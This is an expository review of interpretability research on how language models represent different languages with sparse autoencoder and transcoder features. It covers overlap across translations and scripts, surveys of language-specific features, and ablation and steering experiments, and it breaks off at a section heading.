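In this test, a feature misses if it doesn't fire on the last token, which in a complete sentence is usually the full stop. A feature for airports might fire on the Serbian word for "airport" but be inactive by the end of the sentence. An alarm that checks every token would still catch it. The Golden Gate Bridge test was less strict because Templeton and colleagues averaged the feature's activity over the sentence. When Karne tried pooling over all tokens for the overlap comparisons, taking each feature's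 maximum made nearly all texts look alike, and averages varied erratically between layers. The last token gave the clearest separation from unrelated texts, so it is a good choice for comparing sets of features, but it is less suitable for judging whether a feature detects a concept.

Karne notes that a more general feature might fire where the specific one doesn't. That would matter to someone who wants to know what the model represents, but an alarm that depends on the specific feature would still not go off.

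A feature may also fail to fire only because the model represents the concept more weakly, as in the earlier worked example. At layer 31, the median active feature scored 1.67 times its JumpReLU threshold, so if an unfamiliar script reduced every score by 40%, about half of the active features would stop firing.

It is also unclear how many misses are failures of the label. In 60 misses that Karne examined by hand, the label described the feature's strongest texts at least partly in 92% of cases. But the missed sentence contained the labeled concept at least partly in only 58% of cases, and clearly in 42%. For example, a feature labeled "historical events" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. This is inconsistent, but the label gave little reason to expect the feature to fire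 on any of them.

The hand check had a single judge, who could see the layer and the script. In many of the misses, though, the label had already failed in English because it left out whatever made the feature fire there. Removing the content filter also made little difference to the ratio between the scripts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that features fire inconsistently than that their labels are good in English and bad in Serbian.

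### Training data as an explanation

Averaged over the four layers, miss rates were 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic. Karne points out that the miss rates rise as the language or script becomes less common on the web. In recent crawls by Common Crawl, an organization that archives the web, English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages, Russian of 6.1% and Serbian of 0.2%. A 2016 estimate put Serbian at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic, although Karne's March study had described the two scripts as about equally common.

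This explanation is plausible, but four data points in the expected order are weak evidence for it. Crawl statistics only approximate Gemma's training data, and the selection already favored English and Russian. The miss rates also don't rise in proportion to rarity. On these figures, Serbian Latin is more than 40 times rarer than Russian, and features miss it 7 percentage points more often. Serbian Cyrillic is only a little more than twice as rare as Serbian Latin, yet features miss it another 4 percentage points more often.

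The number of tokens per word follows the same order. Gemma's tokenizer uses an average of 1.2 tokens for an English word, 1.9 for Russian, 2.0 for Serbian Latin and 2.3 for Serbian Cyrillic. Karne tested whether sentences with a larger difference in token count had less overlap between the scripts, but this difference explained only 3% of the variation in overlap. The test didn't cover misses, though, and it considered only how many tokens there were, not which ones. A word broken into unfamiliar pieces could be harder to recognize even if the count is similar. Rare scripts also tend to be tokenized poorly, so the two explanations are hard to separate in a finished model.

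Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, did control the training data. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language. Instead of SAEs they used transcoders, whose features predict the output of the model's MLP layers. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were active across languages under every mixture, and in a model trained without English. So a dominant language isn't necessary for shared features to form. The researchers traced failures in other languages partly to weak features in late layers, where Karne's gap was widest, and partly to tokenization.

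Sin and colleagues found the opposite trend with depth. The gap in average feature activity between high-resource and other languages was smaller at layer 25 than at layer 6. Both results can hold, because Sin and colleagues measured the strength of activity while Karne counted firings, and they used a different model and different languages. They also tried to close the gap by fine-tuning the model so that its activity in other languages matched its activity in English. Activity on Malayalam phrases rose by 88%, but accuracy on a science test in Malayalam rose by only 1.4 percentage points, from about 26%. Low feature activity may be more a sign of poor performance in a language than its main cause.

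The languages compared above, English, Russian and Serbian, are all Indo-European, and Russian and Serbian are closely related, with many similar words. These comparisons therefore don't show how features behave in languages unlike English. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers SAEs for the Qwen models, looked for features related to toxic text separately in each language. The sets of features overlapped most among related languages, especially European ones, and much less among distant ones. An English sentence might so share fewer features with its Korean or Swahili translation than with its Russian one.

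### Shared features that mark punctuation

High overlap can also come from features that have little to do with the content. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) asked whether models use the same features when they solve the same math problem in different languages. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters worked through grade-school problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that a model had solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 per model. They trained SAEs with 128 active features per token and, for each pair of languages, counted how many of the 128 were active in both.

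The share varied widely between models. It was 4% to 6% in Llama and 1% to 17% in Phi, depending on the layer. In the two Qwen models it rose from 11–16% in the earliest layers tested to more than half in the last. In Gemma it was 87% to 96%. The models are of similar size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers then examined nine of the most consistently shared features. Six fired on punctuation where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, such as the full stop after "the final answer is 30". One fired on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German. The other two marked the start of a reasoning step or a change of format. None represented anything about a particular problem, partly because the researchers looked for shared features only on the last token before the answer.

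They also tested whether shared features are interchangeable. While a model processed a solution in one language, they replaced the activity of each shared feature with its value from another language and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. In Gemma, the swap changed the model's top prediction in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer, even though about nine in ten features were shared. A feature can thus fire in both languages and still have values that don't transfer. Gemma is hard to compare with other models on this test because swapping more features tends to disrupt predictions more.

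As a control, Bogdanov and Huang took the replacement values from a different math problem. If shared features carry the content of a problem, these values should disrupt the model more than values from the same problem. They did in five of seven cases with ordinary SAEs. They did not in Gemma, which the researchers attribute to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features regardless of the problem. So in Gemma, a 90% overlap between an English and a Chinese solution is not evidence that the features represent the same problem.

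Gemma's figure may also be partly due to the method. The researchers trained their SAEs on rescaled activations, with the average subtracted, but used unscaled ones in the swap experiment. A component shared by all of a model's activations could then give the same features the highest values on every input. When they rescaled the activations in a follow-up test, the number of shared features changed, and the Gemma layer they tried gave no usable result.

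It is also easy to train SAEs to show more overlap. The researchers trained a second SAE for each layer, adding a loss term that rewarded similar features for the same problem. Similarity between languages rose at nearly every layer, but swaps became less disruptive per feature in only 39 of 78 layers, and in none of Gemma's 16.

Karne's baseline partly controls for this problem. Unrelated sentences also end in full stops, so features for sentence endings raise both the baseline overlap of 0.13 and the overlap of 0.39 between translations. The baseline does not control for features such as quotation marks, digits or news style when a sentence shares them with its translation but not with a random partner. Unrelated sentences with the same punctuation, numbers and genre would be a stricter baseline.

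## Surveys that sort features by language

Comparing paired texts shows how many features a sentence shares with its translation, but not what the other features respond to. Some may fire on anything written in Korean, whatever it says. To find them, researchers give a model many texts in several languages and compare each feature's activity across languages. They can then count how many features in the dictionary respond to one language, to a few or to nearly all. Finding out what those features do inside the model takes an intervention.

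### Measuring how closely a feature is tied to a language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, including French, Korean and Arabic. For each feature $s$ and language $L$, they computed

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activity over all tokens in language $L$, and $K$ is the number of languages. They call this difference monolinguality. They ranked each layer's features by monolinguality and treated the highest-ranked ones as language-specific.

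Suppose a survey covers French, Spanish and Japanese, and one feature fires on short French words such as "de" and "la". Its average activity is 6 in French, 1.5 in Spanish, which also uses those words, and 0 in Japanese. Its monolinguality for French is $6 - (1.5 + 0)/2 = 5.25$.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted how often a feature fires and ignored how strongly. Their method, SAE-LAPE, takes the share $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which the feature fires, rescales these shares so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

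$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

This is the entropy that Heap and colleagues computed, but taken over languages instead of tokens, so a feature that fires in only one language scores 0. The method also requires a feature to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts of some language. It assigns the feature to every language in which it fires at least half as often as in its top language, and calls it language-specific if only one language qualifies.

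The table adds two more invented features, one for word endings that French and Spanish share and one for "pont", the French word for bridge. Each list is in the order French, Spanish, Japanese. The features for short words and for endings fire in nearly every French text.

| Feature | Average activity | Monolinguality for French | Share of tokens | Entropy | SAE-LAPE result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
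| Short French words | 6, 1.5, 0 | 5.25 | 40%, 10%, 0% | 0.50 | French |
| Shared endings | 12, 9, 0 | 7.5 | 40%, 30%, 0% | 0.68 | French and Spanish |
| "Pont" | 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.1%, 0%, 0% | 0 | Excluded |

Of the three features, the one for shared endings has the highest monolinguality for French, because monolinguality is a difference between averages and so grows with a feature's overall activity. Similarly, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature that Deng and colleagues ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish.

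Neither method would pick out the "pont" feature, even though it fires in only one language, because it fires too rarely. These surveys find features that respond to a language in general, so their counts don't estimate how many concepts a dictionary splits by language.

### What the surveys found

Deng and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 sentences per language. In most languages, one feature per layer had a much higher monolinguality than the rest, and in some languages a second one did too. They compared the top features with a random feature, whose monolinguality was close to zero. This is a weak baseline because the highest-ranked of thousands of features will nearly always beat one picked at random.

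A more informative test used mixed-language sentences. GPT-4o wrote five sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and the researchers replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. When a French or Korean noun followed Spanish words, Spanish features fired on it more strongly than when it stood alone, and features for the noun's own language fired more weakly. The shift was larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. So a language feature responds partly to the surrounding text, although five sentences per language is a small sample.

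The survey by Andrylie and colleagues was much larger. They ran 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages through Llama 3.2 1B and examined SAEs for the MLP outputs of all 16 layers, about two million features in total. Only 540 features, or roughly one in 4,000, were specific to one language. Another 503 belonged to between two and 15 languages.

Features tied to one to eight languages clustered in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more clustered in the early and middle layers. This fits the paired-text results, in which overlap between languages peaked in the lower-middle layers. Many of the late-layer features also promote words in their own language, such as an Italian feature in layer 14 that promotes "di", "del" and "della". Language-specific features were distributed similarly across layers in Gemma 2.

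The number of features per language is harder to interpret. English made up 74% of the text used to train the Llama SAEs, and German, French, Spanish and Italian made up the rest. These five languages had fewer language-specific features than the other ten. The researchers suggest that English features may be finer-grained, so that many fire on too few tokens to pass the 10% cut-off. A low count can therefore mean that the dictionary covers a language in more detail.

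Labels for these features can also mislead. Two Korean features have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But every feature in the survey fires in at least 98% of the texts in some language, and far fewer Korean texts can be about King Sejong, so the labels can only describe the strongest firings. When a language model used such labels to predict which texts activate the Korean features, it found only 43% of those texts. SAE-LAPE also classifies one feature as Turkish although it fires most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages, because the method doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires.

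### Identifying a text's language

If language-specific features are sensitive to their language, it should be possible to identify a text's language from the features that fire on it. Andrylie and colleagues counted how often each language's features fired on a text, across all layers, and chose the language with the highest count. They compared the results with fastText, a standard text classifier.

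| Method | Accuracy, 15 languages | English texts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B features | 92.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B features | 91.7% | 0% |
| fastText | 98.3% | 100% |

Nearly the whole gap comes from English. On the other 14 languages, both models' features identified the language of about 98% of texts, the same as fastText. English had the fewest language-specific features in both Gemma models, and counting how often features fire favors languages with more of them. Misclassified English texts were assigned to other languages, and fewer than half of the texts that the 9B features classified as Turkish were Turkish. With Llama 3.2 1B, the method scored slightly below fastText.

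For a similar reason, a German sentence about the Russian chess player Olga Girja was misclassified as Russian using the Llama features. The sentence gave her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The SAEs had 26 Russian features and 13 German ones, and the name activated many of the Russian ones.

High accuracy here means that a language's features, taken together, reliably fire on that language. It isn't evidence about features for particular concepts, and it doesn't show that the model relies on any of these features when it generates text.

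### Removing language features

To test that, Deng and colleagues removed the top two features of a language from the activation $x$ at one layer:

$$x' = x - \hat d\,(\hat d \cdot x)$$

where $\hat d$ is the feature direction scaled to length 1. They then measured the model's loss, which is higher the worse it predicts the next token. The loss rose much more on texts in the target language than on texts in other languages, though the size of the effect varied a lot between layers. In some layers, removing two French features together hurt predictions in French more than the two separate removals combined. In Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate ones.

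This operation removes a direction even where the feature is inactive. In the earlier example, the activation $2 \cdot (1, 0)$ does not fire the feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing that direction still changes the activation to $(1.28, -0.96)$ and shortens it from 2 to 1.6. Some of the damage may therefore come from other features that point in similar directions.

Andrylie and colleagues intervened more strongly, subtracting the directions of all of a language's features at every token and in every layer at once, each at a fixed fraction of its maximum activity. They reported the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss. At a tenth of the maximum, the effect was highly selective for some languages and not selective for others. Suppressing the Portuguese features raised perplexity in Portuguese by 484, from a normal value of about 28, and by no more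 than 11 in any other language. But suppressing the Russian features raised perplexity in Russian by only about 5%, much the same as in Korean.

Worse prediction in a language also doesn't mean that the model has lost an ability it had only in that language. One test was XWinograd, in which the model works out what an ambiguous word refers to and guessing gives about 50%. At a fifth of the maximum, suppressing the Japanese features in every layer cut accuracy on the English questions from 81% to 52%. Suppressing them only in layers 3 to 13 left English accuracy at 81%, and Japanese accuracy was 61%, against 60% normally. So suppressing the features in every layer did general damage, while suppressing them in fewer layers left reasoning in Japanese intact. The features may matter more for producing Japanese words than for understanding Japanese text.

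Deng and colleagues also used language-specific features to steer models into continuing a text in another language. They steered only at tokens where the original language's features fired. This succeeded more often than steering every token in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and it usually did less harm to other languages. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the selective method steered three layers, while the ordinary method steered only the one layer where it worked best.

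### Language or script

A feature that fires only on Hindi might respond to the language or just to its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tested this by applying SAE-LAPE separately to the same sentences in three forms: the usual script, Latin letters with accents and other marks, and Latin letters without them. A program converted the sentences to Latin letters. The researchers then measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets of features selected for each form.

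In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the features selected for a language in its usual script and in Latin letters was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was near zero. Even the two Latin versions of a language had limited overlap. When the researchers scrambled the word order but kept the script, the overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The selected features thus depend much more on which tokens appear than on their order. This is compatible with the effect of Spanish context on French nouns, because each word in a scrambled French sentence is still surrounded by French.

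These results seem to conflict with Karne's, in which the two Serbian scripts activated mostly the same features (an overlap of 0.73). The main reason is probably that the studies compare different sets of features. Karne compared all features active on a sentence, while SAE-LAPE keeps only those that distinguish one language from others, which excludes any feature that represents the same content in every language.

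Suppose a Hindi sentence activates 20 features. Sixteen represent its content and fire in any language or script, and four mark text in the Hindi script. When the same sentence is written in Latin letters, it activates the same sixteen, plus four that mark romanized Hindi. The same model could therefore have an overlap of $16/24 \approx 0.67$ across all active features and $0/8 = 0$ across the language-specific ones.

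The cut-offs may exaggerate the split. A feature that fires on 11% of tokens in one script and 9% in the other drops out of one set, even though it behaves almost the same in both. In the Gemma SAEs, some languages also had so few selected features that the researchers considered some of the overlap estimates unstable.

Another possible explanation is that romanized text is rare in the training data. The researchers argue against this because the larger models they tested could translate romanized text fairly well. That shows these models can process such text, but they might still have learned more shared features if they had been trained on more of it. Better tests would be to train models on equal amounts of both scripts, or to apply SAE-LAPE to Serbian, which the study didn't include.

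Model size explains less. The script study's main models have 1 and 2 billion parameters and Karne's largest has 27 billion, but the separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion.

The separation is also incomplete. One of the Russian features that led to the wrong answer about Olga Girja, in layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B, fires on the name in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Names may be a special case, but this feature was selected by the same kind of method in the same model.

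### Features that look language-specific by accident

A survey will find some features more active in one language even if none of the dictionary's features is specific to any language. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in a study of how parliamentary language has changed in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish.

The researchers used a crosscoder instead of an ordinary SAE. It takes in one sentence from each language at a time and computes a single set of feature activities, but it has a separate decoder for each language, so every feature has five directions, one per language. The longer a feature's direction for a language, the more a given level of activity contributes to rebuilding activations in that language. The researchers call a feature specific if its longest direction is at least four times as long as the next longest. For example,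 a feature with lengths of 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 has a ratio of 5 and counts as specific.

The sentences in each set of five have similar lengths and broad topics, but they are not translations of each other. If only the German sentence mentions a tax, a feature for taxes may help reconstruct only that sentence. The feature could then look specific to German because of the sentence's content rather than its language.

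For the control, the researchers train a second crosscoder in the same way, but fill every position with sentences drawn from all the languages together. The "German" position then holds the same mix of languages as the others, so any feature that looks specific to it is an accident. They accept the split into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the control. If the control had 100, a real crosscoder with 150 would fail and one with 300 would pass, although about 100 of its specific features might still be accidental. The comparison estimates how many features are false positives, but not which ones. The paper doesn't give the control's counts.

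They also check individual features. If the direction of a feature classified as specific to one language also helps explain activations in other languages, they reclassify the feature as shared. This guards against a training artifact in which the crosscoder suppresses a shared direction in one language or splits it among several features.

Surveys of ordinary SAEs could use an easier control, which is to assign the texts to languages at random and repeat the selection. With SAE-LAPE, almost no features should pass, because a feature that fires on a tenth or more of the tokens would fire about equally often in every random group. The 540 features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of sampling. The mix of texts is a bigger concern, because Andrylie and colleagues combined three collections, two of which cover only some of the 15 languages. A feature for a certain style of writing could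 therefore be mistaken for a language feature. Random assignment would not reveal this mistake, but repeating the survey on just the collection that has the same sentences in every language would.

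## Interventions that test whether languages share features

A feature can fire in two languages even if the model uses it in only one. Suppose a feature for plural nouns fires on both English and French sentences, but the model uses a different feature to choose French verbs. Comparing which features fire would miss this difference, but removing the plural noun feature would reveal it, because the model would start to write "was" instead of "were" in English but would still write "sont" correctly in French.Yet if removing a feature has the same effect in both languages, that is stronger evidence that they share it than the feature firing in both.

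The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt as far as the SAE's layer and compute the feature's activity, $f_i(x)$.
2. Replace that activity with a new value, $a$.
3. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the normal one.

The second step is a general form of the change that Templeton and colleagues used to steer the Golden Gate Bridge feature:

$$x' = x + \bigl(a - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i$$

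In ablation, researchers set $a$ to zero. In steering, they choose a value, usually a high one. In swapping, they use the feature's activity on another prompt. For example, if the plural feature has an activity of 5 on "The scientists" and 0 on "Le docteur", a researcher can set it to 5 in the French prompt. If the two languages share the feature, the model's next word should change from "est" to "sont".

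Besides a changed output, the test needs a comparison with random features and a check that the concept changed and little else did, because almost any large change to an activation alters what a model writes. Deng and colleagues and Andrylie and colleagues ablated features tied to one language, whereas the studies below look for features that have the same function in several languages.

### Grammar in 23 languages

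In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied features for concepts such as number, gender and tense. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. For each concept and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a sentence's activations whether the concept is present. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced the probe and kept the 32 most influential.

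For the same concept, these lists overlapped by up to 50% across languages, which means that two lists of 32 had about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Lists for different concepts overlapped by only 14% on average. The overlap between masculine gender and singular number was higher, at 41%, probably because many languages mark both in one ending.

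The researchers called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Ablating all such features in Llama cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter cut it to 64%, so the most widely shared features account for most of the effect. Because the probes are classifiers separate from Llama, their failure shows that these features hold the information but doesn't show that Llama uses them to generate text.

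In a second experiment, the researchers tested the model's own output by steering one hand-picked feature per concept while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, with 64 examples per setting. They turned the steering off before the probes read the translations, so the probes responded to the text and not directly to the intervention. Steering a single feature often changed the intended concept, for example from present tense to past, but for some concepts it often failed. It rarely changed the other grammatical concepts.

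This is good evidence that one feature can have the same effect in several languages. It doesn't show that the effect is equally strong in each, because on more natural sentences the researchers had to tune the steering strength separately for each concept and language. Some attempts still failed or produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on the probe had little effect on the translation.

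### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Unlike an SAE, such a transcoder predicts what the model's MLPs add, using features from the same layer and earlier ones:

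$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read the residual stream at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions they add at layer $\ell$. These features can contribute to many layers, unlike SAE features, which each belong to one. The method lets researchers trace how features influence each other as the model computes its answer.

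Anthropic's researchers made three swaps, each involving a group of related features:

| Features removed | Features put in their place | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

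The first two swaps are the most informative because features taken from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features needed six times their natural activity, far outside the normal range. But the answer changed at about four times the natural level in all three languages, so the effect was similar in strength as well as in kind.

The study also shows that languages can appear to share more features when researchers count which ones fire than when they count which ones have the most influence. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 fired on all three prompts, but only ten were among the most influential features in all three. The features for "large" also promoted the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one.

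To see how general this sharing is, the researchers counted the features that fired on both a paragraph and its translation. According to Anthropic, the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large when Chinese was paired with either of the two European languages. This fits Karne's finding that overlap rises with model size, but the count only shows that the same features fired, not that they had the same effect. The two models also had separate transcoders, which might account for part of the difference.

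The swaps are evidence that languages share a mechanism for one simple kind of question, but they are a less reliable test of each step in it. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually change several features at once and choose the layer where the effect is largest. Their method predicts a change's effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. It also doesn't explain how the model directs its attention, which seems to matter for getting from "small" to "large".

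*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, a transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the model's behavior. A similar error in Claude's transcoder could make the account of the steps wrong, but English-derived features would still have changed the French and Chinese answers.

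### Informal language

Slang is less regular across languages than grammar or opposites. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) looked for features of informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a literal and a slang meaning. The English word "fire", for instance, can mean flames or something excellent. With such words, a feature can't count as a feature of informal language just because it responds to a word that is sometimes slang.

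For each language, the researchers scored every feature by subtracting the share of literal tokens on which it fires from the share of slang tokens on which it fires, then took the 100 highest-scoring features. At layer 20, ten features were on all three languages' lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one. The group shared by all three is small, but chance doesn't explain it. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the number of features on all three lists averaged 0.74 and never exceeded seven.

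Even the shared features were more sensitive in some languages than in others. One fired on 60% of English slang tokens, 29% of Russian and 24% of Hebrew, but on no more than 8% of literal tokens in any of the three languages. Part of the gap may come from tokenization, because the Hebrew and Russian words are often split into several tokens and each token counts separately.

To test the features' effect, Kialy and colleagues averaged the ten feature directions, scaled the result to length 1 and added it to the activation at strengths from −150 to 100. Gemma completed 20 short prompts in nine languages, including six that the researchers had not used to find the features. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

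In every language, formality fell as the strength increased. The correlation ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese and English. Average formality across the six new languages fell from 0.55 at the lowest strength to 0.25 at the highest. About 90% of completions stayed in the intended language, and most of the others switched to English.

The researchers repeated the test in English and German with five random sets of ten features. At strengths of −150, 0 and 150, the correlation was −0.79 in English and −0.74 in German for the slang features, and close to zero for the random ones. The slang result is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing the activation. The control is less useful for ruling out errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Steering the slang features beyond 100 raised perplexity sharply, but the randomly steered text stayed coherent, so the control doesn't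 show how the judge rates garbled text. The main experiment stopped at 100, where perplexity was still low.

The ratings are also less certain in some languages than in others. They correlated with human ratings at 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Five of the six new languages had no human ratings.

The features might stand partly for enthusiasm rather than just slang, and enthusiasm would also make the completions less formal. The two highest-scoring features promote English words such as "dude" and "vibes", but also "awesome" and "coolest", and most of the prompts ask for an opinion, such as "In my opinion, the movie was". Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that slang and literal uses differ in meaning and emotion, and that the features may cover something broader than slang. Comparing the features with a direction for positive opinions in formal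 language would help to separate slang from enthusiasm.

### Moving reasoning features from English to other languages

If a feature has the same function in two languages but is weaker in one, strengthening it in that language should improve the model's performance. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. They chose problems that a model solved in English but not in another language, such as Korean. They then selected features that were the strongest at some token of a correct English solution but at no token of a failed Korean one. They discarded the most common half of these features, which tended to reflect general writing patterns.

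While the model solved problems in Korean, they added the selected features at every token it generated. They scaled each feature in proportion to how much more active it was in correct English solutions than in correct Korean ones. The table gives the percentage of 311 math problems that Gemma solved. Without intervention, Gemma solved 56.9% in English.

| Intervention | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
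|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Add the selected features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Add random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| Add the selected features in reverse | 46.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 |
| Suppress the selected features in English | 54.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| Suppress random features in English | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.5 |

The last two rows give accuracy in English, and the column shows which language the researchers used to select the features.

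The Korean results are consistent with shared reasoning features. Adding the selected features helped, while adding random ones did not, and suppressing the selected features hurt English performance much more than suppressing random ones. In Vietnamese, however, random features helped slightly more than the selected ones, so the improvement isn't evidence for the selected features. In Thai, the gain was only three problems.

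The Korean gain is ten problems. If steering had changed the outcome of 40 problems at random, the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of about six, so a gain of ten would not be very surprising. The researchers also selected features using the model's right and wrong answers on the same benchmark, so the gain could be smaller on new problems.

They express their results as the share of the gap to the reference language that steering closes:

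$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - \text{normal accuracy}}{\text{reference accuracy} - \text{normal accuracy}}$$

With English as the reference, recovery ranged from 2% to 42% across models, languages and benchmarks. Recovery depends heavily on the reference language. Qwen's accuracy on the math problems in Vietnamese rose from 63.7% to 66.6% whether the features came from English or Spanish, but that gain is a 29% recovery relative to English and a 69% recovery relative to Spanish, because Qwen is less accurate in Spanish than in English.

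Of the 28 features selected for English and Korean, 25 fired in both languages, and the other three responded to "of", "the" and "to". The shared features typically fired more weakly in Korean. Song and colleagues conclude that the model has the necessary features but doesn't activate them enough. The small gains suggest that weak activation is at most part of the problem. Similarly, Sin and colleagues found that a large rise in feature activity barely improved accuracy in Malayalam.

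### When a model settles on a language

A researcher can also swap a token's whole activation instead of single features. Qian and Scherrer (2026) did this in *Language Defaults Before Content* to find the layers at which a model's output language and the content of its answer become fixed. They chose sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last prompt token from the successful translation into the failing one, one layer at a time.

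The copied activation could supply the output language, the content or both. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers also copied activations from translations of a different sentence, which can supply the language but not the right content.

Copying the activation had almost no effect before layer 15. When the successful translation was into English, the output switched to English between layers 15 and 16, and the gain in similarity to the correct English translation rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. When the activation came from a different sentence, as a control, the gain rose from 7.8 to 28.5 points. This shows that the activation only made the model write in English and did not supply the sentence's meaning.

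The content made a difference one layer later, at layer 17. When both translations were into the same language, copying from the same sentence improved the output by 1.8 points, while copying from a different sentence worsened it by 2.4. The result was clearer on a reading test with four possible answers. When copying from the same question in a language where Gemma had answered correctly, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question left accuracy near chance.

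Choices between other languages came later, around layer 24, though copying seldom changed them when the languages were closely related. It switched at most 12% of outputs between Norwegian and Swedish. The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
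| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

These layers are where the last token's activation begins to carry the information in a form that affects the output. Other tokens may carry it in earlier layers. In Llama the changes were more gradual, so the first two stages are harder to separate.

Qian and Scherrer then tried to reproduce the switch to English with SAE features. At each layer they removed features for the original language, added features for English, or did both, using three to seven features. The share of outputs in English stayed at its normal 0% to 5%, while copying whole activations raised it to between 76% and 97%. Adding the average difference between successful and failing activations also caused the switch, so the switch behaves like a single direction. But at layer 15, the 50 most relevant features accounted for only 48% of that direction, compared with 80% at layer 13.

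This result doesn't rule out controlling the output language with features. Anthropic's researchers did it in Claude using features in the first few layers, and Harrasse and colleagues did it in their own models using a few features in the last layers. Both used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can act on several layers at once, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed one layer at one token.

Features were more useful for separating language from content. The researchers divided the features active in the copied activation into those that fired on at least 90% of sentences and those that fired on only a few. Removing the second group improved the output by 4.6 points at layer 16, but worsened it by 3.6 points at layer 17, where content begins to matter, and by 18.5 points at layer 28. Removing random features of equal total size did more damage at every layer, so the loss of activity alone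 doesn't explain the pattern.

### Steering strength and the missing part of the activation

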